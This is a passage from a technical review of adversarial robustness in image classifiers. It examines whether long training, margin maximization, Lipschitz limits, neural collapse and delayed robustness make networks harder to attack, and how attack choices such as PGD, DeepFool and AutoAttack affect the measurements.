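On the test images, the five curves nearly coincide for perturbations below about 0.2. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about two grey levels. For larger perturbations, robust accuracy again rises from epoch 38 to epoch 935, and the final checkpoint is clearly better than the first.

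These results partly support the inference from a larger normalized margin to a more distant boundary, since the margin and the measured robustness both rose between epochs 38 and 935. The margin then grew by another factor of 2.6 over more than 9,000 epochs, but robust accuracy improved little or not at all at some perturbation sizes. Lyu and Li remark that the two did not grow at the same speed and suggest that the local Lipschitz constant may have changed during training, though they did not measure it. Another possible reason is that the normalized margin depends only on the worst training image, while robust accuracy counts all of them.

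The attack could also distort the comparison. A network may look robust because the attack receives useless gradients, a problem called gradient masking. The later checkpoints also have much larger scores, which might make the attack harder to tune. Lyu and Li varied the attack's step size and other settings, and the shapes and order of the curves changed little. This makes a tuning problem less likely, but all their distances still come from the same attack.

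The final network makes about 90 errors on the 10,000 test images and the first makes about 70, but it is unclear whether this loss of accuracy is more than chance. If the two networks' errors were independent, the difference would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence. But both networks were tested on the same images and probably share many errors. If they shared 60, the final network would have 30 unshared errors and the first would have 10, which would be much stronger evidence. The table doesn't give the overlap, and it covers a single training run. A separate plot averaged over ten runs shows only a slight change in test accuracy.

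The experiment also covers only one small, easy dataset and a schedule that few people would use. The margin grows much more slowly with a constant step size, so an ordinary run of 10,000 epochs would gain only part of the improvement if robustness depends on the margin in the same way under both schedules. Lyu and Li report no robustness measurements for their CIFAR-10 networks.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training

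Lyu and Li propose combining longer training with a limit on the Lipschitz constant. If the constant can't rise, any increase in an example's margin raises the guaranteed distance to the boundary.

The limit has to apply during training, because a small Lipschitz constant alone doesn't make a network robust. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant reduces the constant to 1 without moving the decision boundary. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the guaranteed distances don't change either.

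A common method is to keep every layer's constant at 1 or below, so that the product of the constants is also at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A penalty can push each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, which preserves lengths. A formula can turn unrestricted parameters into a matrix that never stretches distances. The optimizer can also start from orthogonal matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal. Only the last two methods strictly enforce the limit.

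With a fixed limit on its Lipschitz constant, a network can't keep lowering its loss late in training by scaling up its scores. Suppose two training points with opposite labels are 2 apart and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, so their output margins add up to at most 2. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when both margins equal 1, which puts the boundary halfway between the points. Each point's loss is then 0.313, and the average can't fall further. Béthune and colleagues prove that, in general, some function attains the minimum cross-entropy loss under such a limit, so the scores don't have to grow forever.

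The position of that minimum depends on the temperature τ, which multiplies the scores in the loss. When τ is large, the examples with the smallest margins influence training the most, much as they do late in ordinary training, and the network fits the training set closely. When τ is small, all examples have about equal influence, so the network may end up misclassifying a few difficult ones while gaining larger margins on the rest. Béthune and colleagues found that τ controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. With a large enough τ, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't prevent a network from memorizing noise.

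In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) adjust the limit after every epoch instead of fixing it in advance. They compare the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images, then tighten the limit if the network is overconfident and relax it if it is underconfident. In their runs, the limit first loosened, then tightened as the network became overconfident, and settled at the same value regardless of where it started.

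Limiting the Lipschitz constant does more harm when the estimate of it is poor. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) reports that training with a simple estimate, the product of the layers' constants, made the network less expressive and lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that Lipschitz-limited networks have too little capacity to give every example a large margin, so they designed a loss that enlarges the margin for most examples.

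These studies compare architectures and losses rather than early and late checkpoints, so they don't directly test Lyu and Li's proposal, but they show how much robustness researchers can now guarantee. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that are provably at least a given distance from the decision boundary. Unlike accuracy measured under attack, certified accuracy can't overstate the true robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they reported these results for three Euclidean perturbation sizes.

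| Parameters | Synthetic training images added | Test accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% test accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. Hu and colleagues call this an improvement on earlier Lipschitz-limited networks, but its test accuracy is still well below that of ordinary image networks.

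Without the synthetic images, the larger CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than the smaller one but had lower certified accuracy at the two larger perturbation sizes. Hu and colleagues call this robust overfitting and attribute it to the small dataset, although here it came from making the network larger rather than training it longer. Limiting the Lipschitz constant makes an image's margin a reliable guide to its distance from the decision boundary, but it doesn't ensure that new images will have margins as large as those of the training images.

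## Why a network with the largest margin can still be easy to attack

Long training can keep increasing the normalized margin and still approach a network that misclassifies slightly perturbed inputs. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks on certain datasets in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. On the same data, other two-layer networks classify every example correctly and withstand much larger perturbations, but their normalized margins are below the maximum.

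### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose the data form 100 clusters, 50 labelled +1 and 50 labelled −1. The cluster centres are orthogonal unit vectors, and x_k is the input's coordinate along centre k. Cluster 1 is labelled +1, and at its centre x_1 is 1 and the other coordinates are 0. Any two centres with opposite labels are √2 apart, so no classifier that separates them can keep both more than about 0.71 from its boundary.

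One way to classify these data is with a network of two ReLU neurons. One neuron adds up the coordinates of the 50 positive clusters, the other adds up those of the 50 negative clusters, and the network subtracts the second sum from the first. Its output is +1 at every positive centre and −1 at every negative one.

An attacker can start at the centre of cluster 1, lower all 50 coordinates for positive clusters by 0.01, and raise all 50 for negative clusters by 0.01. The positive sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so the two labels tie and the point is on the boundary. The 100 changes are at right angles to each other, so their combined length is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. With K clusters, half of them positive, the distance from a centre to the boundary is 1/√K.

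A more robust network has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias, so that neuron k outputs ReLU(2x_k − 1). At the centre of cluster 1, the inputs to the other 99 neurons are −1, and a change of 0.01 leaves them far below zero. The attack only lowers the first neuron's output from 1 to 0.98. A perturbation must have length 0.5 to bring the network's output to zero.

Separate neurons don't make the network robust without the biases. If neuron k outputs ReLU(x_k), each negative coordinate of 0.01 contributes its full value, the 50 small contributions add up again, and the distance to the boundary is only 0.14.

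| Network | Normalized margin | Distance from a cluster centre to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Two averaging neurons | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| One neuron per cluster, no biases | 0.0050 | 0.14 |
| One neuron per cluster, with biases | 0.0022 | 0.50 |

The normalized margins are calculated with each neuron's weight divided between the two layers to make the weight vector as short as possible. The most robust network has the smallest margin. Averaging gives a large margin because it needs less weight. The sum of 50 perpendicular unit vectors has a length of √50, or about 7.1, while the lengths of 50 separate unit vectors add up to 50. No two-layer ReLU network without biases has a larger normalized margin on the 100 centres than the averaging network.

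### A perturbation that flips every training point

Vardi and colleagues consider N training points in d dimensions, each of length √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The points must be nearly perpendicular. If s is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them, N can be at most (d + 1)/(3(s + 1)). At least a fraction c of the points must have each label.

A robust network exists for such data. Like the third network in the table, it has one neuron per training point, with a negative bias that makes the neuron output zero at all the other points. If the inner product of any two different training points is at most a·d in absolute value, where a is a constant below 1, changing the network's prediction at any training point takes a perturbation longer than (1 − a)√d/4. Any width of at least N neurons is enough. No network can do much better, because points with opposite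 labels are at most 2√d apart.

Gradient flow approaches the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem rather than leading to this network. Vardi and colleagues proved that at every KKT point, a single vector z can flip the network's classification of every training point. This z is a small multiple of the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones. Subtracting z from a positive point lowers the output from 1 to −1 or below, and adding z to a negative point raises it from −1 to 1 or above. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²N)).

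As in the example, many small changes add up. The vector z contains roughly 1/(cN) of each training point. These N pieces are perpendicular and each has length √d/(cN), so their combined length is √d/(c√N). If N grows in proportion to d, the length of z stays bounded, while the robust network's guaranteed distance grows like √d.

The proof uses the KKT conditions, under which each neuron's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training points. Positive neurons, which raise the output, have weights that point towards positive examples and away from negative ones. Negative neurons have weights that point the opposite way. For a positive example, the argument has three steps.

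1. The output margin of every training example is exactly 1. If some example had a larger margin, the KKT conditions would give it no weight in the sum, and the near-perpendicularity of the points then leads to a contradiction.
2. Subtracting z doesn't increase the input to any positive neuron, so their contribution to the output can't grow.
3. Subtracting z increases the inputs to the negative neurons. Some of these may start below zero, where ReLU hides the change, so the first part of the perturbation brings them up to zero and the rest lowers the output by at least 2.

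The result holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss. Since the perturbation z depends only on the data, it also works against every network that gradient flow might reach on the same dataset. Researchers have also observed in practice that one perturbation can fool a network on many images, and that a perturbation that fools one network often fools others.

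Even if all the points were exactly perpendicular, the limit on dataset size would allow only 261 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Vardi and colleagues relax the condition so that it applies only to the examples with the smallest output margin, and their experiments suggest that the effect extends further. They trained networks on random points in d dimensions, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples, until the loss fell below 10^−30. In the experiments on dataset size, at least 92% of the examples had output margins within 10% of the smallest. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped all of these examples, and varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

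### Accurate on new data but not robust

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new data and much larger training sets by assuming that the examples come from k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Each example is a centre plus random noise, which can be about as long as the centre. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

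Under these conditions, every KKT point classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if the network has far more weights than training examples. But a single perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)) flips the predicted label of almost every new example. Here c is now the share of clusters that have the less common label. A network with at least k neurons could withstand perturbations of length √d/8.

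The weakness therefore isn't a sign of overfitting as measured by test accuracy, and it isn't inevitable with this data. Frei and colleagues note that if the clusters are tight, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example is accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d. Near a given example, the robust network responds to changes in the direction of one cluster, while the network at a KKT point responds to changes in all k cluster directions, much as a linear classifier does.

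Frei and colleagues also have to limit the size of the training set, although the limit grows faster than any power of d. In a larger set, noise would move some examples close to a centre with the opposite label, which amounts to label noise.

### Feature averaging after finitely many steps

No training run reaches a KKT point, so a theorem about the limit may not describe a network trained for 200 epochs. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) follows gradient descent over a finite number of steps. The data are similar, with exactly perpendicular centres. Gradient descent trains only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network, starting from very small random weights and using a very small step size η.

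They proved that, after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, every positive neuron points almost exactly towards the sum of the positive centres and every negative neuron towards the sum of the negative ones. They call this feature averaging, since each centre is a feature that the network could have used separately. This holds until the number of steps is roughly exponential in √k. During this time, accuracy on new data is nearly perfect, but robust accuracy is nearly zero at perturbation sizes of order √(d/k).

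The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k^10, where k is the number of clusters, so ten clusters would need on the order of ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues say these conditions may be stricter than necessary. In a simulation with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, the neurons averaged the centres in the same way.

Averaging happens partly because two labels don't require the network to tell clusters apart. Li and colleagues proved that if each training example is labelled with its cluster, gradient descent makes each neuron point to a single cluster centre. They then recover the original two labels by adding the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative clusters. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

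The softmax suppresses small scores, as the biases did in the example. Suppose the score of each cluster is 10·x_k and the attacker makes the same 100 changes of 0.01. Cluster 1 then has a score of 9.9 and each negative cluster has a score of 0.1, so the softmax gives the 50 negative clusters a combined probability of only about 0.3%.

Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed a network that identifies every cluster with a tiny loss. It also adds the other centres with the same label to each neuron, and it is as fragile as the averaging network. So with cluster labels, the tendencies of gradient descent help robustness.

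The researchers tested this on images by training ResNet18 networks on two-label versions of MNIST (even or odd digits) and CIFAR-10 (five classes against the other five). As the perturbations grew, networks trained on all ten labels kept higher robust accuracy on the two-label task than networks trained on only two. These experiments compare training labels, so they don't show how robustness changes with longer training.

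### Whether robustness falls after perfect accuracy

A network can be non-robust at the end of training without having lost robustness during training. Vardi and colleagues proved that the network that training converges to is non-robust on the training points, and Frei and colleagues proved the same for new points. Both compare that network with one they built by hand, not with an earlier checkpoint of the same run. Li and colleagues cover finite training times, but their bound on robustness has the same order at the beginning and end of the period they study. During that period, the neurons' weight vectors grow longer but barely change direction, so training doesn't fix the weakness, and the bound doesn't show that it gets worse.

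Further training can make a robust network less robust. In the 100-cluster example, suppose gradient flow on the 100 centres starts from the network with biases, where each neuron has an output weight of √5. Raising a neuron's incoming weight has the same effect on the output at its own centre as raising its bias by the same amount, so gradient flow raises both at the same rate. When the weight has grown from 2 to 3, the bias has risen from −1 to 0, and the network has become the one without biases.

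During this extra training, accuracy on the training set stays perfect and the loss per example falls from 0.10 to 0.00012. The normalized margin more than doubles, from 0.0022 to 0.0050, but the distance to the boundary shrinks from 0.50 to 0.14, which makes the network easier to attack.

Under the conditions of Vardi and colleagues or Frei and colleagues, any robust network whose loss is low enough for their theorems to apply must eventually lose its robustness as training continues, because every possible limit of training is non-robust. But ordinary training doesn't start from a robust network. Li and colleagues showed that a network trained from very small random weights averages the clusters early on and has little robustness to lose.

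### The smallest distance and the average distance

Training from an ordinary starting point can also reduce robustness, even in a linear classifier, because the normalized margin depends only on the training example nearest the boundary.

Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights on ten training points, all labelled +1, with nine at (5, 0) and one at (0, 1). After the first step, the weights point along the sum of the points, (45, 1), and classify all ten correctly. Further training turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, (1, 5).

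| | After the first step | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to the boundary | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Average distance to the boundary | 4.50 | 0.98 |
| Robust accuracy at perturbation size 0.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at perturbation size 2 | 90% | 0% |

The classifier becomes more robust to small perturbations and loses all its robustness to larger ones.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar conflict on real images. They used logistic regression to train a linear classifier to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, which a linear classifier can do without error. The smallest distance from an image to the decision boundary kept rising towards its maximum, as the theory of Soudry and colleagues predicts. But the average distance dropped sharply in the first epochs and kept falling after the training error reached zero. These distances can be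 calculated exactly for a linear classifier, so a weak attack could not have produced this result.

The average distances of three CIFAR-10 models (a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network) also kept falling after the training and test errors had levelled off.

Test error never rose in these runs, so overfitting in test accuracy can't explain the decline. Nor can overfitting in robustness, because the average distance in the MNIST task fell on both the training and test images. Wu and Yu conclude that standard training sacrifices the average distance to increase the smallest one. They base this on experiments, not a proof, and point out that the two need not conflict, for instance on highly symmetric data.

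The evidence is weaker for the nonlinear networks. Wu and Yu estimated each distance by dividing differences in scores by the steepest slope they found among random points nearby, for only 500 images from each set. Two of their results for a convolutional network on MNIST also conflict. They report an average distance of 1.01, but a robust accuracy of 87.5% at a perturbation size of 2 would require an average distance of at least 1.75. Either the attack missed many successful perturbations or the estimated distance is much too small.

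A convolutional network on MNIST was also the one exception to the falling average distance, although its estimated average only ranged from 0.94 to 1.08. Lyu and Li used the same kind of network and dataset when they found that longer training improved robust accuracy. The two studies may therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, with the average distance falling in linear classifiers and simple networks but not in every convolutional one.

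According to Wu and Yu, early stopping prevents some of the decline but doesn't produce a large average distance. They added a term to the loss that rewards large output margins on average, up to a cap, and a penalty that restrains the Lipschitz constant. In the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, this raised the estimated average distance from 0.17 to 0.54. Robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.4 rose from 10% to 36%, while plain accuracy fell from 54% to 50%.

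### Data and activations for which a large margin is robust

How much averaging reduces robustness depends on the data. In the example, the averaging network's distance to the boundary is 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. With four clusters the distance is 0.5, so the network is as robust as the one with biases. With ten clusters it is 0.32, and it becomes tiny only with hundreds or thousands. The theorems require nearly perpendicular clusters or training points, and they cover only two-layer networks.

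The activation function also affects robustness. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced ReLU with a variant called pReLU, which raises ReLU's output to a power p and divides it by the length of the neuron's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. For inputs of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary response by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector, raised to the power p − 1. A neuron that points exactly at a cluster centre therefore responds to it as before, while one that points between many centres responds much less to each of them.

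In the 100-cluster example, the more robust of the two networks has the larger margin when p = 3. The cosine between a centre and the average of its 50 clusters is about 0.14, so cubing shrinks the averaging neuron's response to 2% of its former size, and the neuron needs much larger weights to produce the same output. The averaging network's normalized margin therefore drops from 0.035 to 0.0007, while a network with one neuron per cluster and no biases keeps its margin of 0.0050. The network with one neuron per cluster is also the more robust, with a distance of 0.71 to the boundary, because cubing turns a coordinate of 0.01 into a millionth.

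Min and Vidal proved that the critical perturbation size is 1/√K for the averaging classifier and √2/2 for the one with separate clusters. Their theorem covers only these two fixed classifiers, not where training ends or whether robustness falls along the way. They conjectured that gradient flow from small weights leads an ordinary ReLU network to the averaging classifier and a pReLU network with p of 3 or somewhat more to the one with separate clusters. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU part in a slightly different setting. For pReLU, Min and Vidal supported the conjecture with an analysis of early training and a simulation with ten clusters, in which the neurons still pointed at the separate centres after 200,000 epochs.

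Min and Vidal also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Robustness improved as p increased, and accuracy on unaltered test images was slightly higher than with ReLU. But the neurons didn't learn the individual digits, so the cluster theory doesn't fully explain the gain. They suggest that the hidden layer retained more distinct patterns within each class.

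## Robustness and test accuracy measured after perfect training accuracy

The argument that longer training improves robustness also assumes that the distance gained on the training set carries over to new data. No theorem establishes this for the networks people use, so the evidence comes from testing networks at several points in training. In most of these tests, networks trained without adversarial examples became somewhat more robust on test data after reaching perfect training accuracy. The gain varies greatly with the architecture, and standard image networks still fail against perturbations of the size usually tested.

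### Test accuracy of 21 image networks

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues compared networks at the start of the terminal phase with the same networks at the end of training. They trained three types of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. They used only 600 images per class from ImageNet and did not add shifted, mirrored or otherwise altered copies of the training images (data augmentation). The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the start of the terminal phase and at the last epoch.

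| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | 77.19 → 76.56 |
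| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 47.26 → 50.12 | 65.41 → 64.45 | 65.04 → 62.38 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases. Across all 21, the median change was +0.35 percentage points and the mean was +0.50. Four of the gains were below 0.1 points, including DenseNet's on CIFAR-10, where it classified five more of the 10,000 test images correctly. All three declines were on the datasets with the most classes. The largest, 2.66 points for DenseNet on ImageNet, was about five times the mean gain.

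The extra epochs may not have caused all of these gains. Papyan and colleagues divided the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) by 10 twice during each run. In a 350-epoch run, they did this after about 117 and 233 epochs. Smaller steps make the weights less noisy, which often improves test accuracy by itself. If a network reached zero training error before one of these cuts, part of its later gain may come from the cut. They also used weight decay, which keeps changing the weights even when the gradient of the loss has almost vanished.

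The way they chose the learning rate also favours the last epoch. They tried 25 initial values per network (10 on ImageNet) and kept the run with the lowest test error at the last epoch. If chance alone made last-epoch accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, independently of accuracy earlier in the run, the best of 25 runs would end about 0.4 points above the average, slightly more than the median gain. This bias makes the small gains doubtful and the declines more credible, because the declines appeared despite it.

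### Distances to the decision boundary

Papyan and colleagues also estimated how far test images are from the decision boundary. They ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the shortest change that alters an image's predicted label, on 100 test images per network. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the image, takes the shortest step to the boundary of this approximation, and repeats the process until the label changes. The researchers divided the length of the total change by the length of the image and averaged the results.

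This ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 networks between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. Papyan and colleagues report that most of the improvement in robustness during training came in this phase. Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment had a similar result, but the Papyan study covers far more datasets and larger networks, with training settings that were common at the time.

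The median is a safer summary than the mean, which is almost ten times larger because some networks gained far more than others. At least 11 of the 21 networks gained no more than the median of 0.0252, so the other ten must have gained almost 0.5 on average, or half the length of the image. A change that large is usually easy to see. Either some of these networks became very hard to fool, or DeepFool failed to find closer images with a different label.

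A gain of 0.0252 is small compared with the perturbations that researchers usually test. Papyan and colleagues rescaled every pixel to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the dataset. If they measured lengths on these rescaled images, a gain of 0.0252 corresponds to moving a typical CIFAR-10 image, with pixels between 0 and 1, about 0.35 further. Changing every pixel by 8/255, a common limit in tests on CIFAR-10, moves the image by 1.74. A network could therefore improve by 0.35 and still misclassify every image under such an attack.

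The ratio also differs from L2 robustness because it includes images that the network already misclassifies. For those images, a larger distance only means that the wrong label is harder to change. Including them matters most on ImageNet, where DenseNet misclassified 38% of the test images at the last epoch.

Wu and Yu, by contrast, found that the average distance fell during training in a linear classifier and in most of their simple networks. Papyan and colleagues used much deeper networks, applied weight decay, and lowered the learning rate during training, and any of these could explain the difference. They also measured distance with DeepFool, which can overestimate it but not underestimate it, while Wu and Yu used slope-based estimates, which can err in either direction.

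### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues credited the gains in accuracy and robustness to a pattern they named neural collapse. The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier, and its inputs are called features. During the terminal phase, the features of all training images in a class move towards their average, the class mean. The vectors from the overall average to the class means become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two of these vectors approaches 96 degrees.

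At the same time, the last layer's weight vector for each class turns towards that class's mean, and the network increasingly gives each input the label of the nearest class mean. Margin maximization predicts both changes. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent leads to the max-margin last layer, and Papyan and colleagues showed that this layer has exactly these two properties if the features have fully collapsed into this arrangement.

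Neural collapse makes the classifier stable against changes to the features. If ten class means lie at distance 1 from their centre, any two of them are 1.49 apart and each is 0.75 from the boundary between them. But an attacker changes the image, and if the earlier layers magnify that change tenfold, a change of length 0.075 is enough to reach the boundary. Neural collapse doesn't limit this magnification, so it doesn't show that the network has become robust.

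It is also unclear how much collapse on the training set matters for new images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained 15 combinations of datasets and networks to almost zero loss and measured the spread of the features within each class relative to the spread of the class means. This relative spread became tiny on the training images in many of the combinations, but never on the test images.

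They argue that full collapse on test data is practically impossible if every image has to map to the mean of its correct class, because a network trained on ten examples would then have to classify new images as accurately as any classifier could. Collapse on the training set is possible even for a network that labels new images at random.

Collapse can also discard useful information. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, saved it at several points in training, then retrained each version to recognize eight individual classes. The more the features had collapsed, the less accurate the retrained network was. They found the same on MNIST, where the network first learned to tell odd digits from even ones.

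These results weaken Papyan and colleagues' explanation for the gains but don't contradict the gains, because accuracy after retraining on a new task is different from accuracy on the original task, and Hui and colleagues did not measure robustness.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained a VGG network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, well past zero training error. They then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes each pixel's value in small steps that raise the loss, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Ten steps with a limit of 8/255 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%.

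Random noise about the same size as the attack's perturbation barely affected the collapsed features, but the attack moved an image's features from the correct class mean to near another class's mean. When the researchers aimed the attack at a particular wrong label, it succeeded every time.

They also tested networks trained with TRADES, a method that penalizes changes in the output when an attack perturbs the input. These networks were robust even though their features collapsed far less. So strong collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

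### Delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported much larger gains. They trained networks on unaltered data and, throughout training, measured accuracy on test images attacked with PGD. This accuracy often began to rise long after accuracy on the original test images had levelled off, a pattern they called delayed robustness.

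In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images began to rise after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, the network was almost as accurate on these images as on the original ones. A four-layer fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also began to improve after about 10,000 steps, which is 2,000 epochs on such a small training set. The same delay appeared on CIFAR-100, on Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) and in a small language model that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works.

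The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the complete failure that Su and colleagues observed. Training length can't explain much of the difference, since their 400 epochs amount to about 156,000 steps. But Humayun and colleagues removed batch normalization from their networks. When they added it to a convolutional network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, delayed robustness didn't appear or came much later. Humayun and colleagues also used the Adam optimizer without weight decay, while Su and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent and cut the learning rate twice.

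The effect of batch normalization limits the practical relevance of delayed robustness, because the standard ResNet includes batch normalization. Other choices mainly changed when robustness appeared. In various experiments, it appeared earlier with larger batches, wider or deeper networks, or more training data. On MNIST, it appeared later with strong weight decay and when the network had to memorize more randomly labelled images.

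Humayun and colleagues explain delayed robustness by how a ReLU network divides its input space. Each ReLU unit's output switches between zero and nonzero along some boundary, and between these boundaries the network is a linear function plus a constant. They define local complexity as the number of boundaries near an input. To measure it, they take 50 points a short distance from the input, along 25 perpendicular directions and their opposites, and count the units whose output is zero at some of these points and nonzero at others.

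Local complexity typically fell, rose until the network fitted the training set, and then fell again. The last decline always came before the delayed gain in robustness. On two-dimensional slices through the input space, the switching boundaries moved away from the data and gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. They argue that it makes the network simpler around the data and therefore more robust, but they don't have a theory of why it happens so late.

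Low local complexity doesn't guarantee robustness. A linear classifier has no switching boundaries, yet its decision boundary may be very close to the data. Local complexity can also rank networks in the wrong order, as the example with 100 clusters shows. One switching boundary passes through a cluster centre in the averaging network, compared with 99 in the network with one neuron per cluster and no biases. Adding biases to those neurons leaves no switching boundary near the centre. The network with biases is the most robust, but the one with 99 boundaries is more robust than the averaging network.

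### How large scores can distort an attack

Gradient masking could partly explain the late rise in accuracy under attack, because growing scores shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as delayed robustness appears. Humayun and colleagues' Adam runs without weight decay had no loss term to stop this growth.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so it still works when gradients are small, but it can fail when they round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the output margin is above about 16.6, rounding removes the part of the gradient that lowers the correct label's score, though PGD can still raise the scores of wrong labels. Above a margin of roughly 100, the rest of the gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and the image counts as robust in the test.

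DeepFool avoids this problem because it uses the scores rather than the loss. Each step goes to the boundary of a linear approximation, and scaling up all the scores doesn't move that boundary. So the growth of the scores can't explain the distances that Papyan and colleagues measured, although DeepFool may miss closer images for other reasons.

AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, includes some that don't depend on the scale of the network's output scores. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether delayed robustness was real.

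One of its attacks, APGD-CE, tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, much as PGD does. Another, APGD-DLR, tries to reduce the ratio of the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label to the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 7 and the next two score 4 and 1, this ratio is 3/6, and multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change it.

| Attack | How it chooses a change | Effect of multiplying all scores by a constant | Study |
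|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | Small until rounding distorts or removes the gradient | Humayun and colleagues; Su and colleagues |
| Carlini-Wagner | Short change plus a penalty based on scores | Same as changing the penalty's weight, which the attack tunes | Lyu and Li |
| DeepFool | Linear approximation of the scores | None | Papyan and colleagues |
| APGD-CE, in AutoAttack | Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | Same as for PGD | Fahradyan and colleagues |
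| APGD-DLR, in AutoAttack | Gradient of a ratio of score differences | None | Fahradyan and colleagues |
| FAB, in AutoAttack | Linear approximation of the scores | None | Fahradyan and colleagues |
| Square, in AutoAttack | Random changes, kept if they help | None | Fahradyan and colleagues |

Su and colleagues' result is safe from gradient masking even though they used PGD, because their attack found a misclassified version of the images.

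Humayun and colleagues' PGD attack on CIFAR-10 has another weakness. It took ten steps of 0.0156, so without a random starting point it could change a pixel by at most 0.156, which is less than the largest limits they tested (0.16 and 0.20). On MNIST it took 100 steps, which avoids the problem.

### Massive activations

When Fahradyan and colleagues attacked test data with AutoAttack, accuracy still rose late in training in a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The transformers improved even though they used layer normalization, which rescales each input's signals separately. The gains under AutoAttack are good evidence that gradient masking doesn't account for all of the delayed robustness.

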